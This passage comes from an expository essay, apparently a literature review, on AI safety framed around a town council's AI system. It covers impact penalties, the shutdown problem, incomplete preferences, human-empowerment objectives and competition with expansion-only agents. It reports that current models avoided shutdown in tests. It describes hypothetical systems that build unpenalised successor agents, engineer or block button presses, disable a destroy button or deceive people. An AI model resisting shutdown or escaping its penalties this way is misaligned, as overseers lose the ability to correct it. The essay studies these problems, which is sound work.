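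The system builds the data centres if λ is below 1.8 and does nothing if λ is above 75. This version of the formula also penalises gradual growth less than the same growth in one step. A single action that raises all three figures from 10 to 40 incurs a penalty of 3λ, while two successive actions that each double the figures incur λ each, or 2λ in total.

A more serious problem is that the penalty covers only what the system itself could do. Suppose it builds a second agent that pursues high ratings without a penalty and ignores the first system's orders. The second agent might take over the power grid, but the first system can't direct it, so the first system's own ability to hold money, control land or run computations need not change. If the second agent's growth would reduce those abilities, the first system can design it to leave just enough money, land and computing power to keep each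 figure at 10. The first system then gets the higher ratings and incurs no penalty.

The council could extend the penalty to everything the system sets in motion, but someone would then have to decide what counts as another agent. If the penalty covered everybody's abilities, it would also penalise a clinic for making residents fitter and better able to pursue their own plans.

### Accepting correction and shutdown

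Whatever limits the council chooses, it will want to be able to change the system or switch it off. A *corrigible* system cooperates with such corrections. Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a more neutral target than all of human value, since people who disagree about wellbeing can still agree that they should be able to correct the system.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies a simple version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should pursue its normal goal until someone presses the button, then shut down. It shouldn't try to prevent or cause a press, and any new agents it builds should obey the button too.

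A fixed reward for shutting down doesn't achieve this. Suppose the town's system has an expected score of 90,000 points if it keeps running. If the reward for shutting down on request is 50,000 points, the system gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If the reward is 120,000, it gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

Soares and colleagues therefore examine *utility indifference*, an idea from Stuart Armstrong. The designer adds a correction to the shutdown reward so that, for every action, the agent expects the same score whether or not someone presses the button. If the expected score from running rises from 90,000 to 95,000, the correction raises the expected score from shutdown to 95,000 too. The agent then won't give up even one point to change the chance of a press.

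The method fails in two ways. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy building machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would take a little extra time. The agent won't do this, because the correction compensates it for any penalty it would face if it shut down and the machines kept going. For the council, this means a system could stop on request while its copies carried on.

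The other failure arises because the agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. But the agent can build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent values this plan at 10. In the same way, the town's system might arrange to be shut down whenever the survey results were poor.

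Soares and colleagues think that adding penalties for lying to the council or blocking the button is generally unsatisfactory, because an agent that still gains by deceiving people will look for a method that the penalty's definition of deception has missed. They want a design that gives the agent no reason to deceive people.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since proved a more general result. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, sets out its six assumptions, including that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it doesn't care in itself whether anyone has tampered with the button. Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen without a press, and will cause a press if it prefers what would happen after one.

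Thorstad replies that a request to shut down can change an agent's preferences. Suppose the town's system assigns its plan a 1% chance of disaster, and that disaster is worth −100, success 10 and shutdown 0. Carrying on has an expected value of 8.9, so the system prefers to run. If an urgent request from the council leads it to raise its estimate of that chance to 40%, the expected value of carrying on falls to −34 and the system prefers to stop. It might also care about respecting the council's wishes, which would violate the assumption about tampering.

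This works only if the system thinks the council may know something about its goal that the system doesn't. Soares and colleagues imagine a system told to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. The council's request is evidence that the residents object to the drugs, but the system's goal doesn't depend on whether they object. Thorstad's reply is therefore stronger for a system that has learned to care about people's wishes than for one that only maximises ratings.

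Evidence from current models is mixed. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for another problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when they were also told how to shut themselves down. The models may have been trying to finish their assigned work, but an operator may not have time to find the right wording in an emergency.

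*ShutdownMod* (2026) can test more varied situations. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent's earlier work and lets the agent check that the request is genuine before deciding whether to stop. The paper also analyses the reasons agents give for carrying on, such as putting the task first, and how easily they can tell that they are being tested.

### Having no preference about when to stop

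Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it has preferences between two courses of events only if they last equally long. The town's system would prefer a good year to a bad year, but it would have no preference between a year of work and a month of work followed by shutdown.

A system can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between running for a month and running for a year, one extra point in the longer run would make it prefer the year. But a person who can't decide between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician usually still can't decide if the law firm offers another £10. If extra points likewise leave the system without a preference, they give it no reason to delay shutdown. Eckersley's partial ordering similarly leaves some populations unranked.

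*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for incomplete preferences. It models shutdown as a game in which the machine can block shutdown, cause it or defer to a person. The machine's best choice should never be to block a shutdown the person wants or cause one the person doesn't want. Non-Archimedean utilities allow some considerations to outweigh any amount of others, so a designer could in principle rank obedience above every gain in ratings.

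Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues used Thornley's idea to train agents in small grid worlds. The agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. Training rewarded them for collecting many coins relative to the length of the game, and for making short and long games equally likely. They came close to the best possible result on both.

Thorstad objects that this sacrifices too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or two in a long one. A normal agent chooses the long game and gets two, while an agent that chooses the length at random averages 1.5. If the long game offers 100 coins, the averages are 100 and 50.5, and the gap grows without limit as the long game offers more. In the town, such a system might randomly stop halfway through a vaccination programme. The objection is weaker if the council can decide how long the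 system runs, since the system then doesn't have to choose.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) also finds that agents with certain kinds of incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both of two attractive principles of decision theory. Independence holds that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which is better. Negative Dominance holds that nobody should prefer one gamble to another unless at least one outcome of the first is better than at least one outcome of the second. An agent that gives up one of these principles might still be safe and useful, but its designers would need to check how it chooses between gambles as well as between guaranteed outcomes.

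The proposal also leaves open what happens to copies. A system with no preference about how long it runs might still build a successor that outlives it. The council would have to specify whether the successor's time counts as part of the same run.

### Protecting what people can choose

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that an AI should protect and increase people's power rather than try to make them happy. Power here means people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. The system needs a model of how people behave, but it doesn't try to learn what they want.

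In Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, the calculation starts with *C*, the probability that a person would reach a certain goal if they had it, with a discount for delay. A person's power is

*I* = log₂ Σ*C*^ζ,

where the sum covers all the goals the person might have. A resident who can choose freely among eight certain outcomes has 3 bits of power, and doubling the options adds one bit. The constant ζ is above 1, so reliable options count for more. With ζ at 2, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, is worth nothing.

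The system then combines everyone's power as

*P* = −log₂ Σ2^(−ξ*I*),

where the sum covers all the people who count and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours the least powerful. With ξ at 1, raising a resident from 3 bits to 4 reduces their term from 1/8 to 1/16, and the next bit reduces it only to 1/32. Someone who already has enormous power adds almost nothing by gaining more, so a super-beneficiary doesn't dominate the total.

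With ξ at 1, taking away one person's last choice between two options can't be offset by giving any amount of power to one other person who has the same choice, but it can be offset by giving enough to two such people. To ensure that no gain in power for the other residents could offset such a loss for any one of the town's 10,000 residents, the council would need ξ to be at least 13.3.

The formula gives no reason to create a million new residents, because every extra person adds a positive term to the sum and lowers *P*. But this creates a problem like Plan C's. Suppose all 10,000 residents have 3 bits and ξ is 1. If half of them die and the council removes them from the list, *P* rises by one bit. If they stay on the list with no power, *P* falls by about two. The council therefore still needs a fixed register. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their approach will likely raise questions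 of population ethics and of who counts as human.

Their system also maximises softly, choosing better actions more often but not always the best, in case the measure misses some important kind of power. In a small grid-world experiment, a robot shared the space with a person whose way was blocked by a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. By their analysis, the system would also avoid offering people an overwhelming number of choices and would sometimes ask for confirmation before carrying out an order.

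But this AI would not fully accept shutdown. It would usually leave a pause button working but disable a destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help to people. If people relied on it heavily enough, it might disable the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham list protecting its own existence among its likely behaviours, so it would still have an instrumental reason to make backup copies. They also warn that it might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, or mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them coordinate.

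Power isn't the same as wellbeing, either. A resident could have a bus pass, savings and free evenings and still rate her life at 4 because she is grieving. This system would leave her free to seek help but wouldn't aim to make her feel better. It would avoid the drugs and wireheading that come with a goal of happiness, but would do less about unhappiness that more options can't relieve.

### What restraint costs

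Thorstad calls the performance lost to a safety measure a *safety tax*. In the quantilizer example, choosing from the best 1% of plans gains 0.80 points, while the unrestrained search gains 1.46. A heavy impact penalty rules out some useful data centres along with the dangerous ones, and a system that accepts shutdown will sometimes stop when it should have carried on.

By Goodhart's law, some of the extra 0.66 points may come from flaws in the survey, so residents may lose little or even gain when the system doesn't pursue them. But other councils choosing a system will see the ratings more easily than residents' actual wellbeing, and by that measure the unrestrained rival's gain will look almost twice as large.

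## Competing with agents that care only about expansion

Suppose the council has solved the earlier problems. Its system's goal is for the residents to live well, the measure of wellbeing is sound and the limits hold. A neighbouring town has a system whose only goal is to expand, so it pays for a clinic only if healthier residents would help it expand. Both systems can copy themselves, buy land and found new towns. The council's good goal may not be enough, because a system that spends nothing on wellbeing for its own sake can spend more on growth.

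### What a tenth of growth costs

Two hypothetical populations of agents start at equal size. The expanding population puts everything into growth and grows at 10% a year, compounded continuously. The caring population diverts a tenth of its growth to wellbeing, so it grows at 9%. After *t* years the expanding population is e^(0.01*t*) times as large as the caring one. The caring population's share of the total is then 1/(1 + e^(0.01*t*)), which falls from 50% to about 27% after 100 years and to less than 1% after 500.

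Spending less on wellbeing slows the decline but doesn't stop it:

| Part of its growth that the caring population spends | Its share after 100 years | After 500 years | After 5,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth | 26.9% | 0.7% | Practically zero |
| A hundredth | 47.5% | 37.8% | 0.7% |
| A thousandth | 49.8% | 48.8% | 37.8% |

If the population diverts a tenth as much from expansion, the same decline takes ten times as long. Any permanent sacrifice, however small, therefore leads to the same decline if the competition lasts long enough.

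Yet nobody has taken anything from the caring population. After 100 years it has grown to about 8,100 times its original size, and its rival to about 22,000 times. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) distinguishes two senses of "outcompeted" that fit this case. In one, the rivals gradually obtain the caring agents' resources, and the caring agents die out. In the other, the caring agents survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up a shrinking share of the population and own a shrinking share of its wealth. Bostrom calls the caring agents *eudaemonic*, meaning that they keep consciousness and activities they value for their own sake.

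He considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the rivals use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives. Whether the council should agree depends on whose wellbeing it counts. If it counts only the 10,000 people on its register, and they are safe and happy, it has lost very little, but on the total view it has lost more than 99% of the wellbeing that was possible.

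The second outcome can also turn into the first. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light gains resources far more slowly than a population can multiply. Growing at 10% a year for 500 years would multiply a population by about 5 × 10²¹, but a sphere 500 light years in radius contains perhaps two million stars. Unless the agents learn to get vastly more from each star, they run out of unclaimed territory, and the faster-growing population can then keep growing only by taking resources from others. Strictly enforced property rights would protect the caring agents' holdings, but Bostrom doubts that such rights would last, because powerful rivals could seize property in a coup or get governments to pass laws in their favour.

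Competition can change behaviour well before anyone loses. A council that expects its neighbours to outgrow it may close its swimming pool now and put the money into data centres. Bostrom expects the same of larger powers, which might give up much of what they value merely because they expect to be outgrown.

### Minds that outsource themselves, and work without joy

Bostrom describes two scenarios in which evolution continues to produce complex, intelligent systems but destroys what people value. Both involve *uploading*, which means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as software. In the scenario he calls the Mindless Outsourcers, the loss happens in stages:

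1. Some people upload themselves and make many copies.
2. Engineers learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules and connect modules from different minds.
3. Modules that follow a common standard work together better, so they earn more.
4. Uploads start to buy in abilities that they used to have, beginning with arithmetic and moving on to language and eventually decisions about their own lives.
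5. Uploads that prefer to think for themselves become like people who knit their own cardigans. They enjoy it, but they are less efficient, and over time the others displace them.

Competition with agents that care only about expansion could lead to a rich and technologically advanced society in which no one is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be there to benefit from the wealth. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he sees no basic moral difference between neurons and silicon.

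He admits that the modules might not separate so neatly. A mathematics module may work well only with a language module built to match it, and both may need a matching module for decisions. The most efficient bundle might then be about the size of a human mind. But human minds evolved under the limits of biological brains, which can't copy a skill or send large amounts of data directly to one another. There is no strong reason to expect the same design to be the most efficient without those limits.

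In the other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers remain conscious, but competition leaves no place for humour, love, games, art or friendship. The fittest workers do intense, repetitive work nonstop, perhaps to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. People enjoy dancing and conversation because those tastes helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but the same tastes may not help an upload.

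Bostrom uses both scenarios to argue against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution has led to better things so far and will go on doing so. He doesn't predict either one. The past is weaker evidence for the Panglossian view than it seems. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to study the question would live on one of the others and look back on a long run of success.

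Gómez-Emilsson describes the likely winner of such a contest as a pure replicator that doesn't care whether conscious states, its own or anyone else's, feel good or bad. It would accept continuous suffering in order to survive and reproduce. Its main advantage is that it uses no resources to make the world better.

He argues that selection favours such agents because of how they choose their tools. Suppose two programs can run a town's buses. One handles 1,000 requests a second and enjoys the work, while the other handles 1,010 and suffers. An agent that cares about feelings will usually choose the happy program and give up about 1% of the output. A pure replicator chooses the faster one without considering the suffering. Over many choices, the pure replicator outgrows the agent that cares, unless something in their surroundings rewards concern for others.

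Selection can remove whatever a replicator doesn't need for copying itself. *Technology will destroy human nature* describes a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put viral RNA into a dish with the raw materials for copying it, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. The strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations they had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220, because everything the virus had needed outside the dish, such as instructions for a protein coat, had become a burden. The essay predicts that technology will do something similar to people by removing the constraints that make human traits useful.

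The comparison is imperfect, though, because Spiegelman kept supplying the dishes, and the stripped-down strand could not have survived without them. Agents that have to earn or seize their own resources could not become nearly as simple, because they need to keep every ability that helps them do it. But those abilities need not include enjoyment.

### Expanding first and creating happiness later

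The growth example assumes that the caring population devotes resources to wellbeing every year. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that it could wait. If it devotes nothing to wellbeing for 500 years and starts only when no territory is left to claim, it still has half of everything, compared with 0.7% if it had devoted a tenth of its growth to wellbeing throughout.

Shulman imagines two civilisations that start to settle space at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people living rich and happy lives, while the other, the Locusts, wants only to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that land, build more probes and send those further. Each probe needs engines, fuel, shielding, a small factory and an enormous store of technical and astronomical data. An instruction to create happy lives once the expansion ends might add one part in a billion to that data. It could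 even be just a command to obey orders that arrive later.

Shulman suggests that the extra instruction might slow a probe by just one part in a trillion, since data make up only a small part of its mass. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the other civilisation would be 0.01 light years behind, a distance that light covers in less than four days. Chance factors, such as the positions of stars along the route, would matter far more.

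This penalty leaves the slower civilisation only slightly behind because the race is finite. The expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe could follow, so only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable. In an endless race, even this penalty would be fatal. After a trillion trillion light years, the slower civilisation would be a trillion light years behind, and the Locusts would have surrounded it long before.

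This is a strong reply to the claim that caring about anything except growth must lose. The exact penalty is a guess, but even if it were a million times larger, the slower civilisation would be only 10,000 light years behind after 10 billion light years. The plan depends much more on whether anyone could carry it out than on the size of the penalty. The economist Robin Hanson accepted its logic in a comment, provided that the caring civilisation first competes as aggressively as everyone else and uses a place for its own purposes only once that place is too far behind the frontier to affect the race. He added that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

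His answer works for the probes, but the people who fund their launch would have to give up benefits for themselves in favour of minds that might not exist for billions of years. A resident who rates her life at 4 gains nothing from happiness that begins after her death, so a council that counts only present residents can't use this plan. The plan works best for an agent that wants as many happy minds as possible and doesn't mind when they live. Such an agent may also be hard to tell apart from a pure replicator until the race is over.

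### When the race uses up the prize

Hanson reached a bleaker result in an earlier paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He models colonists who travel between "oases", places such as stars where they can find resources. He assumes that colonists have varied values, that nobody can enforce ownership of an oasis before someone lands there, and that the expansion lasts long enough for selection to determine who leads it. The leaders will then be the colonists who can sustain the highest average speed.

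In the model, a colony grows and then launches *N* probes, which Hanson calls seeds, and one in *A* survives to found another colony. Successive colonies in a line are a distance *x* apart and are founded a time *T* apart. The colonists at the front are those with the highest speed, *x*/*T*, for which *N*/*A* is at least 1.

Suppose each colony launches 1,000 seeds and ten survive. Another line of colonists could leave each star sooner, with fewer resources, and send out 400 faster seeds of which only one survives. That line would no longer grow in number, but it would pull ahead. Colonists can keep giving up survivors for speed until they have none to spare, so Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier, on average just one seed from each colony founds a new one. Each colony then uses its star's whole industry to replace itself once, a little further out, which leaves nothing for wellbeing.

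*The Great Filter* adds that colonists who linger, travel slowly or choose not to replicate become outnumbered. Hanson (2003) put the general point more strongly on a mailing list, saying that without unified control over the universe, nobody can take over evolution in the long run. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate their behaviour during a crucial period.

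Hanson's model leaves some room for Shulman's plan. It predicts that few colonists stay far behind the frontier and that large amounts of resources go unused there, which a patient civilisation could turn into happy lives. Shulman adds that burning resources for speed makes less sense as unclaimed places run out, and that nobody who cares about using the last of them has a reason to burn their resources. However, the stragglers in Hanson's model are mostly in a hurry to catch up, because they descend from colonists who won by hurrying. The patient civilisation would have to preserve its wish to stop through every generation of this selection for speed.

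How hard that is depends on the number of generations. Suppose a variant that has dropped the wish to stop leaves 1% more descendants each time it lands. After 1,000 landings, its numbers relative to the original have grown by a factor of about 21,000, but after two landings they have grown by only 2%. *Space races* similarly points out that Hanson assumes colonists travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to act on, whereas long-distance settlement has few generations and uses limited resources. *Relativistic Colonization* describes a proposal by Armstrong and Sandberg in which a single solar system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe then sends copies to the stars there.

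*Space races* also warns that the long-distance plan was not designed for speed, so rivals within a civilisation might depart from it. Copying errors seem less of a problem, because software can compare several copies and correct the differences. But Bostrom notes that even perfect copying would not stop minds from changing as they learn, gain new abilities and join with others.

### Copying a rival's methods

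Shulman's civilisation survives by doing whatever its rival does until the final step. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) generalises the idea. The name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy herself. Since the players can't both win, the second player has no such strategy.

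The assumption, applied to the future, is that a group of humans could match any strategy an AI with bad goals and similar resources might use to gain influence, and gain about as much. Christiano specifies *flexible* influence, which people can decide how to use later. This matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an AI with other goals controls 1%. If the humans are split into 99 groups with equal resources, each group has as much as the AI. If every group can copy the AI's methods, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, leaving humanity with 99% of the total. For example, when the AI makes a good investment, an AI that works for people can make the same investment on their behalf.

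Under this assumption, groups only keep the shares they started with, so it doesn't help a group that starts with a small one. Copying a strategy also works less well for a minority than for a majority. If an agent gives contracts only to those who share its values, a majority can do the same, but a minority has fewer allies to choose from.

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. The most important is a failure of alignment itself: if people can't build capable AI systems that work for them, they can't copy what such a system does for someone else. Several of the others apply even if they can:

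- Humans need food, air and a working environment, so a rival can threaten them with an engineered plague. They can't make the same threat against software.
- A rival may be able to change what people want by persuading them, and some values may be easier to spread in this way than others.
- A group that makes up only 1% of all agents could threaten to destroy the world unless it receives half of everything. The other 99% have no way to copy the threat.
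- A reckless agent can use a productive technology that might end the world, while cautious agents leave it alone.
- People care about the present as well as the future.

Christiano gives numbers for the last of these. If the AI puts all of its 1% into influencing the future and people put in only a tenth of their 99%, they contribute 1% and 9.9% of the total, and the AI could end up with about 9% of the influence.

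This resembles the growth example, except that Christiano expects the loss to happen only once. If people set aside a fixed part of their wealth for the future and invest it as well as the AI does, that part keeps its share from then on. In the growth example, the caring population spends part of its growth every year, so the loss compounds. Christiano adds that a majority could recover even the one-off loss, perhaps by taxing those who save.

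He concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough to the truth for people to reason as if it were and then study the exceptions. A majority can also stop a minority from doing something harmful.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that people may not understand a rival's subtler strategies well enough to copy them. If so, an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that overrides them, and the council might not be able to have a system that both accepts correction and competes at full strength. Christiano replied that users could give broader instructions, asking their AI to gain influence on their behalf and make sure that they remain in control of it. That answers part of the objection, but the users still have to be able to tell whether they are in control.

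### Rivals that want the waste itself

In a talk in July 2025, Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values can compete with other values, even if everyone can build AI systems that do what their owners want. He distinguishes this from whether humans can compete as workers. Parents who hire a security guard for their children don't have to be good at fighting, since the guard works for the parents' values. Similarly, humans could be hopeless workers in an economy of AI systems and still have AI systems competing successfully on their behalf.

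He distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. Some competition leaves everyone worse off than an available alternative, as in an arms race where both sides would prefer smaller armies. Suppose two civilisations are racing for 200 unclaimed stars. Each can burn 20 stars' worth of resources to travel faster. If both do it or neither does, each claims 100 stars. If only one does it, that civilisation claims 140 and the other claims 60. The caring civilisation ends up with these amounts to use:

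| | Rival holds back | Rival burns 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caring civilisation holds back | 100 | 60 |
| Caring civilisation burns 20 | 120 | 80 |

Burning leaves the caring civilisation with 20 more, whatever the rival does. If the rival wants to turn its stars into paperclips, it faces the same choice, so both burn and both finish with 80. Both would prefer 100, and an enforceable agreement would let them have it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such problems, because all sides want a solution and better technology may make agreements easier to keep.

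If the rival is what Carlsmith calls locust-like, it wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no later use for them, so it gains nothing from an agreement to burn less. It might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. The caring civilisation could match that speed only by destroying what it was racing for, and holding back won't persuade the rival to do the same. The strategy-stealing assumption fails here because consuming resources is both how the rival competes and what it wants.

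Carlsmith describes other ways good values could be at a disadvantage. Agents who won't lie or steal may face rivals who will. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny, and he thinks it's risky to assume otherwise just because liberal societies have done well for about a century. Agents who think less carefully may also move faster, even when they would regret their choices on reflection.

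An agent gains another advantage if it doesn't care what its successors want. In the earlier example, the town's system stopped at 10 copies because each new copy might acquire a different goal and do damage. A rival that accepts whatever goals its copies acquire doesn't have that reason to stop, and it doesn't spend resources checking them.

An audience member pointed out that many of these handicaps could equally affect agents with bad values. Carlsmith agreed that he had made the argument easier by choosing the rival. Nobody should expect any set of values to beat every possible competitor, and real competition might never produce the worst one. He also doubts that competitiveness can be measured on a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

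Selection may produce something close to locusts without anyone designing them, though. An agent that starts to value power or growth for its own sake may gain an advantage over one that stops when it has enough. Carlsmith expects this to create gradual pressure, so agents that partly value expansion for its own sake are likely to appear long before agents that care about nothing else. He came to regret the word "locust" because it suggests a pest.

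### Whether defence is easier than attack

Locusts, the agents that care only about expansion, are less of a threat if they can't take what others already hold. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives about an 80% chance that defence in space is mostly easier than attack, and concludes that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is surprised by how often people tell him they are confident about space warfare. If defence isn't easier, a civilisation that cares about wellbeing must also put resources into an arms race, and it can't negotiate with opponents who enjoy building weapons.

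The 20% figure depends on how much the caring civilisation holds when the fighting could start. Suppose it holds half of the reachable stars, and keeps them all if defence is easier but loses them all if attack is easier. On average, it keeps 40% of the reachable stars. That is a fifth less than if its half were safe, and three fifths less than if it had them all. Strong defences don't recover the stars that the locusts reached first.

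The same commenter names two dangers that would remain. One is *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of the present state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If it can be triggered at all, an agent with very few resources might be able to trigger it. The other is a race to launch the first probes, which would put any civilisation that stopped to think about what it wanted at a disadvantage.

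Even if war breaks out, the more efficient side would not necessarily eliminate the other. Bostrom points out that intelligent agents, unlike plants competing for the same soil, can form alliances, and advanced ones might be able to prove that they will never change sides. Caring agents who join the winning coalition on good terms could then be permanently safe. He still regards this as a risky route to peace, with substantial losses.

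### What might survive because it is useful

The growth example also assumes that every unit spent on wellbeing is lost to growth, but happy workers may be more productive. If the caring population spends a tenth of its growth on wellbeing and this makes the rest of its effort 12% more effective, it grows at 0.9 × 1.12 × 10%, or about 10.1% a year, and slowly overtakes its rival. A gain of about 11% would be enough to break even. However, once the rival notices, it will put resources into happiness only to the extent that this increases output.

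Gómez-Emilsson offers some encouragement by pointing out that a large part of today's economy exists to sell good experiences, and that cheerful people tend to be motivated and useful. When someone in Carlsmith's audience suggested that markets reward goodness, Carlsmith replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to buying power. If agents who value pleasant lives own 0.7% of the wealth, about that share of the market will go to supplying such lives.

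Art, play and display may have survived among humans partly as signals. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and Bostrom considers whether advanced minds might keep music and humour for similar reasons, but he is sceptical. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, which uploads don't need to reproduce. An auditor who can inspect a mind directly may also use fewer resources than an elaborate performance would. And some displays simply waste resources, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

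Pleasure might be an efficient way to process information. In Gómez-Emilsson's best case, pleasant states do this better than any alternative, so even pure replicators would fill the world with bliss because it is useful to them. In the worst case, only unpleasant states have this advantage. He thinks it much more likely that each is useful for some tasks. This is speculation, since nobody knows how to measure the feelings of an arbitrary physical system or whether most such systems have any.

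Carlsmith suspects that people underrate how much of value could survive among locusts, agents that care only about expansion. To cross space and defeat rivals, locusts would need advanced technology, great intelligence and the ability to keep learning. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also contain many strategies and constant change, unlike a universe tiled with paperclips or hedonium. He is less hopeful about pleasure, and even less hopeful about kindness, because cooperation benefits locusts only when their partners can offer something in return.

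One questioner doubted that even the intelligence would last, since a superintelligence could start a mindless blight in each new galaxy and move on. Carlsmith answered that a blight would lose to any cleverer rivals it met, though he accepted that locusts need not always be superintelligent. He suggests the result might resemble nature today, which people already disagree about. But he finds it plausible enough that unlimited competition would be very bad, and concludes that the best futures would need to restrain it, at least where locust-like agents are involved, despite the dangers of enforcing such limits.

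## Changing what competition rewards

The caring population fell behind agents that care only about expansion because success in that race depended only on growth. But people can influence what gets an AI system copied. If councils renewed contracts only for systems that improved residents' lives, systems could spread by helping residents.

### Whether selection favours selfish systems

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, expects natural selection among AIs to work against people. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gives three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, new individuals inherit traits from earlier ones, and some variants leave more copies than others. Like Lo and Zhao, Hendrycks thinks AI development meets these conditions. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour systems that replace human workers, deceive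 people and gain power. He calls such systems selfish in the biologist's sense, meaning that their behaviour spreads them at the expense of others, regardless of their intentions.

An obvious objection is that developers and users do the selecting. Unlike a bacterium, which divides on its own, a language model gets another copy only when someone pays for one. Heylighen makes a related point when he calls language models "allopoietic", meaning that they produce things for others, whereas a living organism keeps producing itself.

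The objection shows that selfishness needn't win. Hendrycks's three conditions imply that some traits will spread, but not which ones. Selfishness spreads if helping people reduces the number of copies a system gets and nobody compensates for the loss. This can happen even when people make all the choices, as when councils picked the systems with the most flattering reports. Competition also limits what the choosers can afford. If a considerate system does 5% less work for the same money, a council may accept that, but a haulage firm with a 3% profit margin probably can't.

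Lo and Zhao emphasise that helping spreads only if the return goes specifically to the systems that helped. General gratitude is not enough. If one company's systems make a town healthier and richer, the town can afford more AI systems of every kind, so rivals that did none of the work also benefit.

### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao propose one way this could happen. Their paper, a preprint in a draft of November 2026, is theoretical and tests no real AI systems. It imagines families of AI systems that compete to grow. Each family consists of many instances, which are fixed amounts of computing power that share the same model and infrastructure. The model works in cycles of training and deployment, each lasting between three months and a year:

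1. Each instance either does something useful for people or spends everything on its own family's growth. Lo and Zhao call these behaviours aligned and self-directed. A family passes on its share of aligned instances, *f*, from one cycle to the next.
2. In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance earns enough to pay for *m* new instances. An aligned one gives up a fraction *c* of this and pays for *m*(1 − *c*).
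3. With probability *p*, a failure hits the whole family at once, perhaps through a flaw in the shared model or the loss of its power supply.
4. After a failure, people restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. Each restored instance leaves *h*ₕ successors. Every instance also leaves *h*ₐ successors through the family's own ability to repair itself.

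The family's long-run growth rate per cycle is then

*p* log[(1 − *s*)*h*ₕ + *h*ₐ + *f*(2*s* − 1)*h*ₕ] + (1 − *p*) log[*m*(1 − *cf*)].

The formula uses logarithms because growth compounds from cycle to cycle, so one nearly total loss can undo many good cycles. Aligned instances lower growth in normal cycles but protect the family when it fails.

Lo and Zhao illustrate the model with a 2% chance of failure per cycle and a cost of alignment of 10%. Suppose also that people restore the right instances 95% of the time and that no family can repair itself. Over 50 cycles with one failure, families with different shares of aligned instances compare with a purely self-directed family as follows:

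| Share of aligned instances | Relative size after 49 normal cycles | Gain from better restoration | Relative size after 50 cycles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | ×1 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 0.48 | ×3.7 | 1.76 |
| 50% | 0.08 | ×10 | 0.81 |
| All | 0.006 | ×19 | 0.11 |

The family with 15% aligned instances falls to less than half its rival's size before the failure. People then restore 18.5% of it but only 5% of the rival, which puts it well ahead. A completely aligned family gets the best protection, but this slows its growth so much in normal cycles that it ends up far behind. The result doesn't require any instance to care about people or to know that its behaviour protects the family.

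### How accurate people must be, and how dependent the systems

The share of aligned instances that gives a family the fastest growth is

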